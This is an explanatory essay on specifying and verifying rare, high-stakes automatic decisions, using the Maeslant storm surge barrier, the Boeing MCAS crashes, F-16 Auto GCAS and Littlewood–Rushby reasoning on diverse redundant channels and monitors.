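# Specifying and Verifying Automatic Decisions That Are Rarely Needed and Catastrophic If Wrong

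## Decisions that are rarely needed, and the Rotterdam storm surge barrier as an example

Some automatic systems exist to take one critical action that is rarely needed. They stand idle for months or years, then have to work at the first attempt. Examples include nuclear reactor shutdown systems and automatic emergency braking in cars. An AI agent that must raise an alarm when it finds something dangerous in its work faces the same kind of decision. Engineers have described one example, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam (Maeslantkering in Dutch), in unusual detail. A computer program there decides when to close the sea route into Europe's largest harbour.

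Reliability engineers call a situation that really needs the critical action a *demand*. At Rotterdam, a demand is a storm surge high enough to threaten the land behind the barrier. The system makes a *wrong hold* if it doesn't act when there is a demand, and a *wrong act* if it acts when there is none. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails when a demand occurs. The Dutch norm for the Maeslant barrier is a pfd of 0.01, according to EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026). This means one failure in a hundred demands on average. If demands come once in ten years, a system with this pfd fails to meet a demand about once in a thousand years.

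The pfd leaves out wrong acts, since those happen when there is no demand. A separate measure, the *wrong-act rate*, is how often the system acts without a demand, per decision or per year. A design has to do well on both measures. A barrier that stayed shut permanently would never fail to be closed in a storm, but it would ruin the port. Leaving the barrier open permanently would reduce the wrong-act rate to zero but give no protection from storm surges.

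Most software improves because people use it every day and report its faults. A system of this class is dormant almost all the time, and its faults stay hidden while it is dormant. Bakker, Rovers and Mooyaart (2025), in *Storm Surge Clusters, Multi-Peak Storms and Their Effect*, define dormant failures as failures of non-operating parts that nobody can observe without additional testing. Real demands are also so rare that a long service record without failures is weak evidence about the probability of failure on demand (pfd). There is also no safe default. A faulty lift can usually just stop, but a storm surge barrier that stays open may flood a city, and closing it does harm of its own.

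### The barrier and its closing steps

In 1953 the sea flooded a large part of the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The country then built dams and raised its dikes, which left one large gap at the Nieuwe Waterweg, the artificial mouth of the Rhine and the shipping route to Rotterdam. A fixed dam there would have kept out the sea, but *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) gives two other requirements that made a movable barrier necessary. Ships had to be able to reach the port at all times except in unacceptable weather, and the Rhine had to be able to flow out, or its water would flood Rotterdam.

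The barrier consists of two hollow floating gates, one on each bank. Each gate is 210 m wide and 22 m high, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that owns and runs the barrier. Steel arms connect each gate to a ball joint on the bank, and the gate and its arms swing around this joint, which is 10 m across. In normal weather the gates rest in dry docks beside the channel, and ships pass through an opening 360 m wide.

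The Dutch measure water levels from NAP, a reference close to mean sea level. Bakker and colleagues describe the closing procedure, which starts when the forecast exceeds 3.0 m above NAP for Rotterdam or 2.9 m for Dordrecht, a city further inland. A team goes to the barrier, and the system estimates when to start closing. A couple of hours before the gates must shut, water fills the docks so that the gates float. The dock doors open, and a drive on each bank pushes its gate out to the middle of the channel. Valves then let water into the hollow gates, which sink onto a concrete sill on the bottom.

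When the barrier closes depends on the flow of the Rhine. At moderate flow, it closes once the water level at the barrier passes 2.0 m. When more than 6,000 cubic metres a second enter the Netherlands at Lobith, on the German border, it closes earlier, at the turn of the low tide, to leave room in the basin behind it for the river water that will collect there. After the surge, when the levels on both sides are equal, pumps empty the gates, the gates float up, and the drives pull them back into their docks.

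### Three programs: BOS, BesW and BesL

The contractor chose a fully automatic closure to avoid human error (Mooyaart, 2025, *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*). Chaudron and colleagues estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that a person fails at a task as complex as deciding on a closure and carrying it out. They report that manual control would have undermined the barrier's reliability.

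*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes how three programs divide the work of operating the barrier. BOS, the decision and support system, decides when the barrier closes and opens. It sends commands for the major phases of a closure to BesW, the control system at the barrier. BesW runs the pumps, valves and doors to flood the dock, open the dock door, and make the gate float or sink. BesL controls only the locomobile, the machine that pushes a gate into the river and pulls it back. Each bank has its own BesW and BesL. BOS directs both banks by sending its commands to the northern BesW, which passes them to the southern one.

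The division separates whether the decision is right, which depends on BOS and the forecasts it receives, from whether the machinery carries it out. A wrong hold, which floods the land behind the barrier, can happen because BOS computes too low a water level or because the gates do not leave their docks even though BOS is correct. The pfd of the whole barrier has to cover both failures. BOS has been in service since October 1998, and its builders wrote much of its specification in mathematical notation.

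### Three ways the decision can go wrong

The most obvious error is to leave the barrier open during a dangerous surge. More than 1.5 million people live in the area it protects. Flooding can also occur if the barrier collapses, or if it holds but too much water flows over it or river water builds up behind it, but Mooyaart calculates that over 70% of the floods to be expected in Rotterdam would happen because the barrier had not closed.

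The wrong act is to close the barrier without need, which Chaudron and colleagues estimated would cost shipping millions of guilders, the Dutch currency of the time. Even the yearly test closure, which Rijkswaterstaat can plan around, holds up ships for more than fifteen hours. The regional broadcaster WOS announced one from 12:50 on a Saturday to 04:25 on the Sunday in *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*. An unneeded closure also blocks the Rhine, and when the river is swollen, this can cause the flooding that the barrier is meant to prevent.

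The remaining error is failing to reopen the barrier after a correct closure. River water keeps arriving behind the gates while the sea falls with the tide. Once the water inside is higher than the water outside, it pushes the gates towards the sea, in the opposite direction to the surge they normally hold back. Chaudron and colleagues warn that this pressure could destroy the whole barrier, which is why the requirements for BOS were ten times stricter for opening than for closing. In some storms the gates have to float up between two peaks to release river water, and then sink again.

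A failure to reopen is also a wrong hold as defined above, with opening as the critical action. BOS therefore has two critical actions, and its design must cover both. It has to detect the demand to close while the gates are in their docks and the demand to open while they lie on the bottom, which follows within hours.

### The record of closures

The barrier opened in 1997 and first closed for a storm on the night of 8 to 9 November 2007. Rijkswaterstaat had lowered the threshold to 2.6 m for that storm season to try the barrier in real conditions. Odé (2007), reporting for the trade magazine *H2O*, found that staff were reviewing their tests and inspections from the storm to learn which parts to adjust or replace. The barrier next closed for a storm more than ten years later, on 3 January 2018. That day, all five large Dutch barriers closed at the same time for the first time, according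 to DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands closes all five storm surge barriers* (2018).

Neither of those closures took place at the normal threshold. The barrier first closed automatically at that level on 21 December 2023, during storm Pia, according to *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), Rijkswaterstaat's official report on the storm.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December, about 01:00 | BOS pages the operational team |
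| about 03:00 | The team is complete; BOS expects to close at 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port receives an early warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives the request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | The signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates float out of their docks |
| about 20:40 | The gates begin to sink |
| about 21:30 | Both gates rest on the bottom |
| 22:20 | The sea at Hoek van Holland peaks at 3.13 m |
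| 22 December, about 02:00 | The river behind the gates stands higher than the sea |
| about 04:00 | The gates are afloat again |
| about 04:30 | The gates are back in their docks |
| about 05:00 | Shipping resumes |

BOS controlled the whole closure. The team supervised, ready to step in if BOS failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but did not need to. The gates went out at the minute BOS had predicted about seventeen hours earlier.

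Closing the barrier successfully removes part of the evidence that the closure was needed, because nobody can then measure how high the water would have risen with the barrier open. The forecast for Rotterdam, which assumes an open barrier, was 3.00 m, but with the barrier shut the water there reached only 2.44 m. The best check is the gauge at Hoek van Holland, on the seaward side, where the peak was 3 cm above the forecast. The demand was therefore very probably real, though this is inferred from another gauge.

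Water levels during the storms Austen and Boelo in October 2026 stayed well below the threshold. At Vlaardingen, between the barrier and Rotterdam, the water rose to 2.37 m, according to Hart van Nederland's *40 centimeter water boven kade in Vlaardingen* (2026). It covered a quay to a depth of about 40 cm, and a local brewer again had to use sandbags and pumps. Under the decision rule, a level like this does not count as a demand, so holding is the correct decision, even though people on the low quays have to deal with the flooding.

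All this leaves very little experience to learn from. By the end of 2023, the barrier had faced only one demand at its normal threshold in more than 26 years. One successful closure would be expected whether the system's pfd was one in a thousand or one in ten. Harold van Waveren, Rijkswaterstaat's senior adviser on flood safety, told EenVandaag in October 2026 that the software is due for replacement. Even this evidence may therefore soon lose much of its value, because the new programs will start with no experience of storms.

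### How often to expect a closure

The designers expected a closure about once in ten years, and the record is consistent with that. If demands arrived at random at that average rate, the chance of seeing no more than one in 26 years would be about one in four. *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier* (Van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017) finds a similar rate in water levels measured at Hoek van Holland since 1888. After correction for sea level rise and sinking land, the measurements include ten events above 3 m, or about one in thirteen years.

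Sea level rise shortens the interval quickly. The highest water level of each year follows, to a good approximation, a Gumbel distribution, a standard description of yearly extremes. For rare events, the level *y* that the water reaches on average once in *T* years is then

*y* ≈ μ + σ ln *T*,

where μ is roughly the level of an ordinary year's maximum and σ, the scale, is 0.26 m at Hoek van Holland. If the sea rises by an amount *d*, a surge needs *d* less height to reach the threshold, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold by *d*. The frequency of closures therefore grows by a factor of e^(*d*/σ). That factor equals 2 when *d* is 0.26 × ln 2, or 18 cm.

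Dutch climate scenarios give a sea-level rise of 15 to 40 cm for 2050, compared with 1981–2010. Van den Brink and de Goederen find that this would make closures 1.8 to 4.6 times as frequent, assuming that winds, tides and river flow stay as they are. A barrier that closes once in ten years would then close once every five or six years at the low end and once every little more than two years at the high end. If the pfd also stays the same, failed closures become more frequent by the same factor, so an equally reliable barrier gives less protection. More frequent closures would also bring more experience, but they would shut the port for more hours.

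Two demands can also come close together. A successful closure may still damage the barrier, for instance when a gate lands roughly on the sill, and Bakker and colleagues write that repairs can take from several weeks to a year. If a second surge comes during repairs, the barrier may be unable to close. The measured record contains no two events above 3 m within a year of each other, so van den Brink and de Goederen used 6,282 years of simulated weather to estimate how often two closures would fall close together. They estimated that two closures occur within a month about once in 150 years, with an uncertainty range of 70 to 390 years, and within a week about once in 330 years. Storms cluster and come mostly in winter, so one surge makes another more likely in the days that follow. Pairs of closures are also more sensitive to sea level rise than single closures, and their frequency doubles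 with every 10 cm of rise.

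## Define the demand, the two errors and what each costs

People have to agree on what a demand is before they can count wrong holds and wrong acts. In December 2023 the forecast water level for Rotterdam was exactly 3.00 m. If the sea had stayed a little lower, two careful people could have disagreed about whether the barrier had needed to close.

### A demand that an observer can check afterwards

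A usable definition of "a dangerous storm surge" names a quantity, a place, a level and a period, as well as the data for checking later whether one occurred. For the Maeslant barrier, a surge might count as dangerous if, with the barrier open, the water would have risen above 3.00 m at Rotterdam or 2.90 m at Dordrecht during the storm. Nobody can measure that level once the gates are shut, so engineers have to reconstruct it by rerunning the water model with the measured wind, sea level and river flow. They should choose the model in advance and state its error. If the reconstruction is accurate to within 10 cm, a storm that comes out at 3.04 m at Rotterdam belongs in a third category, "undecided", and the operator should report the number of errors with and without the undecided storms.

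The definition also needs a deadline and a counting rule. If the gates reach the sill after the water has passed the dangerous level, the system has made a wrong hold, even though it eventually acted. A storm with two peaks may need two closures, and the pfd depends on whether the operator counts that storm as one demand or two.

The pfd of the whole barrier has to use the physical definition of a demand, because a forecast can miss a storm altogether. If a demand occurred only when the forecast passed 3.00 m, a missed storm would create no demand, and the flood that followed wouldn't count as a failure. The forecast-based definition is simpler, since anyone could check it in the log, and it suits a test of the software. The requirements for BOS lean towards it. As Chaudron and colleagues word them, they limit the chance of not closing the barrier when a closure is "deemed necessary".

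### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Under the physical definition, an act can be wrong even when the decision behind it was good. Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of a demand and closing the barrier is the sensible response. Seven in ten such closures will turn out to be unneeded, but the decision to close was still good each time. An operator who keeps the barrier open at the same 30% has made a bad decision, even if no demand follows.

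A reasonable forecast can still be wrong. Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model*, reran sixteen years of Dutch water-level forecasts. The forecast of 28 November 2020 gave no more than an even chance that the water at Hoek van Holland would pass 1.70 m in the next three days. The water reached 2.23 m, 74 hours after the forecast. The next forecast run had already corrected the error, which is a reason to decide as late as the action allows. How late a closure can be decided depends on how long the preparations take. In December 2023, the port received the request to stop shipping 3 hours and 40 minutes before the gates moved.

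Reviewers can judge a decision separately from its outcome only if the system stores the measurements, forecast, software version and calculation results from the time. They can then replay the decision using only that information. Forecasts need a different check, called calibration. When the forecast gives a 10% chance of a demand, a demand should follow about one time in ten. One missed storm is little evidence about calibration, and because demands occur only about once every ten years, engineers can check it only at lower water levels.

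### The cost threshold

How likely does a demand have to be before the system should act? Let *p* be the probability of a demand, given everything the system knows. Let C_act be the cost of a wrong act and C_hold the cost of a wrong hold, each measured against the right decision in the same situation. (The port also loses hours in a needed closure, but that loss is part of the right decision and drops out.)

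If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_act. If it holds, the expected cost is *p* × C_hold. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* × C_hold > (1 − *p*) × C_act,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_act / (C_act + C_hold).

If an unneeded closure costs 20 million euros and a flood costs 20 billion (illustrative figures), the threshold is 20 million divided by 20.02 billion, or about 0.001. The barrier should therefore close when the chance of a flood reaches about one in a thousand, and 999 in 1,000 closures made at that threshold would be unneeded.

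The threshold depends on how high the Rhine is, so a single fixed probability can't be right for both a low river and a swollen one. If an unneeded closure would trap river water and cause 2 billion euros of flooding, the threshold rises to 2/22, or about 0.09. If the closure has only a one-in-ten chance of causing that flooding, its average cost is 220 million euros, including shipping losses, and the threshold is about 0.011.

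The same formula explains why cheap preparations should start earlier than expensive ones. Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues report that the barrier's computer system switches from "at rest" to "operational" at a predicted level of 2.30 m, and the operational team comes to the site at 2.60 m. The barrier closes only at 3.00 m.

These are water levels, not probabilities, so we have to estimate the cost ratio roughly from the size of the forecast errors. In the model that Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues studied, the errors have a standard deviation of about 25 cm for a surge of 2 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a forecast of exactly 3.00 m means the water has a 50% chance of passing 3.00 m, a 9% chance of passing 3.33 m and a 0.1% chance of passing 3.77 m. Closing at a forecast of 3.00 m therefore fits a probability threshold of 0.001 if costly flooding starts at about 3.77 m. If it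 starts at 3.00 m, the same rule implies that an unneeded closure is as bad as a flood.

### Whether expected cost can handle a catastrophe

Many people distrust this kind of sum when one of the losses is a catastrophe. The formula treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 20 billion euros as equal to a certain loss of 20 million. A port can absorb a loss of 20 million, but a city that floods bears the full 20 billion rather than the average. There is also no agreed way to value deaths in euros.

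The usual reply is to give the catastrophe more weight. If a flood counts for ten times its damage in money, C_hold becomes 200 billion and the threshold falls to about 0.0001. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so they can be measured in any unit people accept. Another option is to cap the chance of a wrong hold, as the Dutch norm does, and then find the rule with the fewest wrong acts under that cap.

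This reply works well when only one error is catastrophic. If a wrong act can also flood the city, the extra weight should apply to both errors, and the threshold stays at 0.09. The weight on a wrong hold also cannot grow without limit, because the threshold would fall towards zero and the barrier would never open.

A harder problem is that small probabilities are the least reliable. The Dutch forecasts start from 50 runs of a weather model with slightly different initial conditions, so counting runs can't give a probability between zero and 2%. The barrier's maintenance model gets smaller values by placing a normal distribution around each run, so a figure of 0.001 depends heavily on the assumed shape of that curve's tail. Giving the flood more weight doesn't fix this, but it helps to consider how the figure might be wrong. If a stated 0.001 is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01, the average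 is about 0.005. Uncertainty by the same factor in both directions is therefore a reason to act sooner.

### Errors per decision and errors per demand

The pfd is measured per demand and the wrong-act rate per decision, and a system makes far more decisions than it meets demands. CGI, which developed BOS, says the program calculates the expected water levels every ten minutes, which makes 52,560 decisions a year. At that frequency, one wrong act per century is one in 5.3 million decisions, or about 1.9 in ten million.

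Next to a pfd of 0.01, that figure looks fantastically strict, but the comparison means nothing until both errors are in the same unit. Cost per year is a convenient one:

yearly cost = demands per year × pfd × C_hold + wrong acts per year × C_act.

If a demand occurs every ten years, the pfd is 0.01 and a flood costs 20 billion euros, wrong holds cost an average of 20 million euros a year. One wrong act per century, at 20 million euros, costs an average of 0.2 million a year. On these figures, money spent on preventing wrong acts would mostly be better spent on lowering the pfd. But if a wrong act costs 2 billion euros, the two errors have the same average yearly cost.

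The error rate per decision is also easy to misread because successive decisions are correlated. They use the same gauges, the same software and often the same forecast. Suppose a faulty forecast stays in use for six hours and makes all 36 decisions wrong. The average number of wrong decisions is still the rate per decision times the number of decisions, but the errors come in runs of 36, and each run causes only one unneeded closure. An average of one wrong decision per century would then mean one unneeded closure in 3,600 years. A designer who can tolerate one unneeded closure per century could accept an error rate 36 times higher, about 6.8 per million decisions.

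Correlation between decisions raises the risk that wrong holds will lead to a missed demand. If the decisions were independent, a system that wrongly held one time in ten would have a one in a million chance of doing so six times in a row, so it would hardly ever miss a demand. But whatever caused the first error will probably cause the sixth, so deciding every ten minutes gives much less protection than the number of decisions suggests. It also gives less evidence, because the 52,560 decisions in a year cover only about 700 high tides.

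### False alarms and misses in sixteen years of forecasts

Storm closures are too rare to measure the trade-off between wrong acts and wrong holds, but maintenance at the same barrier offers a substitute. Work has to stop when the water there reaches 1.70 m, because waves and ship wakes then reach the low ground beside the gates, and water can spill over the dock doors. Since late 2021, staff have used a probability model to help judge whether the coming days are safe for work. It warns against work when the chance of passing 1.70 m exceeds 1%, the critical probability set by experts.

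Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues, of the University of Southampton and Rijkswaterstaat, ran this model on the forecasts from 2008 to 2023 and compared 5,802 three-day outlooks with the levels measured at Hoek van Holland. A false alarm is a wrong act, which wastes working time, and a miss is a wrong hold, which puts workers at risk.

| Critical probability | False alarms, out of 4,910 safe outcomes | Misses, out of 892 unsafe outcomes |
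|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,626 (33.1%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 10% | 667 (13.6%) | 36 (4.0%) |
| 50% | 121 (2.5%) | 287 (32.2%) |

False alarms made up 33.1% of the safe outcomes and 28.0% of all outcomes. The abstract mistakenly gives 33.1% as the share of all outcomes.

Raising the critical probability from 1% to 10% removes 959 false alarms and adds 35 misses, which is a good exchange unless a miss does more than about 27 times as much harm as a false alarm. The formula sets the critical probability at 1% if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, 10% if it does nine times as much, and 50% if the two are equally harmful. At each of these ratios, the matching row of the table does have the lowest total harm of the three.

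The researchers found the highest "balanced accuracy" at 10%, among the values they tried. This measure is the average of the share of unsafe outcomes and the share of safe outcomes that the model gets right. It implicitly treats a miss as 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because there were 5.5 times as many safe outcomes as unsafe ones. That ratio comes from the tides and weather at Hoek van Holland, not from the danger to workers. The danger depends partly on what happens after a miss. At the barrier, an alarm sounds and work stops when the water reaches 1.70 m, which makes a miss less dangerous and justifies a higher critical probability. A city has no equally simple remedy if the barrier stays open in a storm.

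The misses in these results are correlated too. In a test with a 1.90 m limit, the model missed eight times, and six of those misses came in pairs on consecutive days. The model combines the chances for successive high waters as if they were independent, but one storm can raise several in a row. This assumption probably overstates the total risk and causes some of the false alarms, though the study does not measure how many.

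### MCAS, where Boeing underestimated the cost of a wrong act

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. Aircraft do not normally fly at such angles, so demands on MCAS were rare.

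A wrong hold would have left the pilots with a lighter control column, while a wrong act could crash the aircraft. Because the second error is so much worse, the threshold is close to 1, and the system should act only when a demand is almost certain. The original MCAS, however, acted on the reading of a single sensor.

Boeing had classed an unneeded MCAS activation as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, traces this to Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement at once and correct it. In simulator tests, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. Such a failure also sets off a stall warning and alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes,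 which divide the pilots' attention.

Because of this hazard classification, Boeing did not have to analyse failures extensively, according to the news site ThePrint. The site also reports that MCAS could at first move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended the function to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Pilots assessed the new version in a simulator, and the hazard classification stayed the same.

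On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots corrected it, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed again. It did this more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure in which the two sensors differed by 59 degrees. The crash killed 157 people.

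The wrong activations on the Lion Air flight were almost perfectly correlated, because one bad sensor caused them all. Together they also did more harm than the sum of what each would have done alone. Each one moved the stabiliser a further fixed amount, and after several the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone. Assessing each activation separately would miss this combined effect.

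The redesign addressed each of these points, according to the summary of the review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control to override it.

### Auto GCAS, where "do no harm" comes first

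US F-16 fighters carry an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Between 1992 and 2004, before the system entered service, the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which a controllable F-16 flew into the ground, with 24 deaths (Fabara 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*).

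*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL project's guide to open-source versions of the system, ranks "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "avoid ground collisions" third, and reports that the F-16 system has the same priorities. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a paper on the F-16 system, likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

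"Do no harm" means that the system switches itself off if it can't verify, for example, which way up the aircraft is, because a mistaken manoeuvre could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. "Do not interfere" matters because pilots turn off a system that keeps taking the controls without need, and it then protects nobody. In the cost threshold, the cost of a needless pull-up therefore includes, besides a moment's annoyance, the chance that the pilot disables the system multiplied by the value of all the protection lost afterwards.

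Taken literally, a strict ranking would forbid the system from ever acting, since any action carries some risk of harm. The ranking works on the F-16 because the system can wait. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes very agile manoeuvres that begin at the last second. By then a collision is nearly certain unless somebody acts, so the system can avoid most wrong acts without missing many demands. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The same ranking would be dangerous for the Maeslant barrier, which needs hours to close and has to decide while the forecast is still uncertain.

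On slower aircraft, the system also has less room to wait before taking over. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a version that NASA designed for light aircraft. It prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when the researchers applied it to position data from more than 8,000 real flights, totalling a little over 3,000 hours, they found that it would have taken over needlessly on over 30% of them, especially near airports. That is at least one needless takeover for about every 75 minutes of flying. Few pilots would leave such a system switched on, so most would lose its protection.

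## Divide the decision among software, backups and people

Adjusting a single decision rule to reduce wrong acts causes more wrong holds, and vice versa. To reduce both, a designer has to add another set of sensors, another program or a person. Engineers call each complete path from measurement to command a *channel*. Extra channels help only if they fail on different occasions, and how the designer combines them determines which error becomes rarer.

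### Voting between channels

Suppose, for illustration, that a channel fails to signal closure in 1 of 100 storms that require it and signals closure needlessly in 1 of 1,000 lesser storms. With two such channels, the designer can let either one close the barrier or require both to agree. With three, designers commonly have the barrier close when any two signal closure.

We first assume that the channels fail independently. Under "either of two", the system misses a demand only if both channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But either channel can close the barrier by itself, so wrong acts almost double. Under "both of two", a wrong act requires both channels to err at once, which has a probability of one in a million. But the barrier stays open if either channel misses a demand, so wrong holds almost double. Under "two of three", the system fails when at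 least two channels fail, which has a probability of 3*q*² − 2*q*³ if each channel fails with probability *q*.

Real channels share some weaknesses. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several supposedly independent parts for one shared reason, such as an error in a forecast that they all use. A simple model assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures comes from causes that make all the channels fail together. If that share is 10%, each channel's 0.01 probability of a wrong hold splits into 0.001 from shared causes and 0.009 from its own. The pfd of "either of two" is then about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108, almost eleven times the figure for independent channels.

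| Scheme | Wrong holds per million demands, independent | Wrong holds, 10% shared | Wrong acts per million lesser storms, independent | Wrong acts, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 100 | 1,081 | 1,999 | 1,899 |
| Both of two | 19,900 | 18,901 | 1 | 101 |
| Two of three | 298 | 1,241 | 3 | 102 |

If shared causes account for 10% of each channel's errors, no scheme gets below 1,000 wrong holds or 100 wrong acts per million, because those causes make every channel wrong at once. Adding a third channel and letting any one of the three close the barrier would lower wrong holds only from 1,081 under "either of two" to 1,001, and would raise wrong acts to 2,797. Halving the shared part to 5% would lower wrong holds under "either of two" to 590 without a third channel.

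"Two of three" is the only scheme in the table that improves on a single channel for both errors. The other two schemes make sense when one error is much worse than the other. The redesigned MCAS, which checks two sensors, works like "both of two".

### Where shared failures come from

Copies of one program can obviously fail together. *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability* (Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues, 2014) considers a nuclear shutdown system with four physically separate divisions. The separation does not protect against a software fault that all four contain. Processors that started together may run out of memory together, a corrupt message may disrupt every processor that receives it, and a rare, untested sequence of measurements may cause all the processors that handle it to fail.

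Some of these faults crash the processor, which then sets its outputs to predefined safe values. Staff can notice a crash, and those in the operating record lasted only minutes. A wrong limit in the requirements is harder to find, because the program keeps running normally and gives the wrong response only when a demand comes. The software platform studied had worked in more than 60 nuclear-related plants without a common-cause failure, but the researchers could not use that record to estimate the probability of a fault that only a demand can reveal.

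Having separate teams write different programs for the same task helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, review experiments in which such programs did not fail independently. This can happen even when the programs share no code and the teams never communicate, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in ten is difficult, and each program fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and never on the rest. Each program then has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01. Both fail on a difficult demand with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so the joint pfd is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. That is ten times the 0.0001 that independent failures would give.

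### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for one kind of pair. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no faults, and its pfd had to be 0.001 or lower. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer can plausibly claim that its design is *perfect*, meaning that the system will never have a critical failure.

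The claim may be mistaken, so it gets a probability. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*_A be A's pfd and *p*_B the probability that B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system misses a demand only if both channels miss it. If B is perfect, that cannot happen.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A fails. The chance of a joint failure is then at most the chance that A fails *and* B is imperfect.
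3. B's perfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once *p*_A and *p*_B are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore gives no information about it, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

pfd of the system ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

Difficult demands no longer prevent us from multiplying the two probabilities, because the second is the chance that B is imperfect, not the rate at which B fails on demands. If A misses 1 demand in 100 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both miss a given demand is at most 1 in 10,000.

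That figure averages two very different possibilities. There is a 99% chance that B never fails, and a 1% chance that the system may be no better than A alone, with a pfd of up to 0.01 for as long as it is in service. Nobody can tell the people who live behind a single barrier which case applies to them.

The argument also depends on several assumptions. "Perfect" refers to the failures that really matter, so a proof that B meets its written specification is strong evidence but not conclusive, because the specification may be wrong. The model covers only design faults, not worn or broken hardware, and assumes that the channels share almost no equipment. Nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. For example, if A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood the task, B's developers may have misunderstood it too.

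Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one extra term, *C*, the probability of a fault common to both channels:

pfd of the system ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B.

In their example *C* is 0.00001, *p*_A is 0.001 and *p*_B is 0.01. The product of *p*_A and *p*_B is also 0.00001, so the total is 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. Lowering both to 0.0001 would shrink their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because, as with voting, it can't fall below the shared part, *C*.

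### What the extra channel does to wrong acts

Littlewood and Rushby confirm that an "either of two" design can increase wrong actions, because the extra channel, B, can also shut down the reactor without cause. The added rate is the probability that B is imperfect in this respect, multiplied by how often it would act wrongly if it were. Because demands are rare, even a low rate of wrong actions may cause more total harm than B prevents.

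The analysis also covers monitors, simple channels that watch a complex system and raise an alarm when it goes wrong. A monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect makes undetected failures much rarer. But where a false alarm would do serious harm, the chance that the monitor is capable of raising one may have to be as low as 1 in a million. That requirement can be looser if testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise a false alarm.

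In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system had rated healthier could not send out its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. The condition made the backup depend on the same faulty health rating as the system it was meant to check.

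On American Airlines flight 903, in May 1997, the monitor worked as specified. It was designed to treat a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and trigger a reset. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Proving the monitor's code correct would not have helped, because a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data.

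### Small rules around learned components

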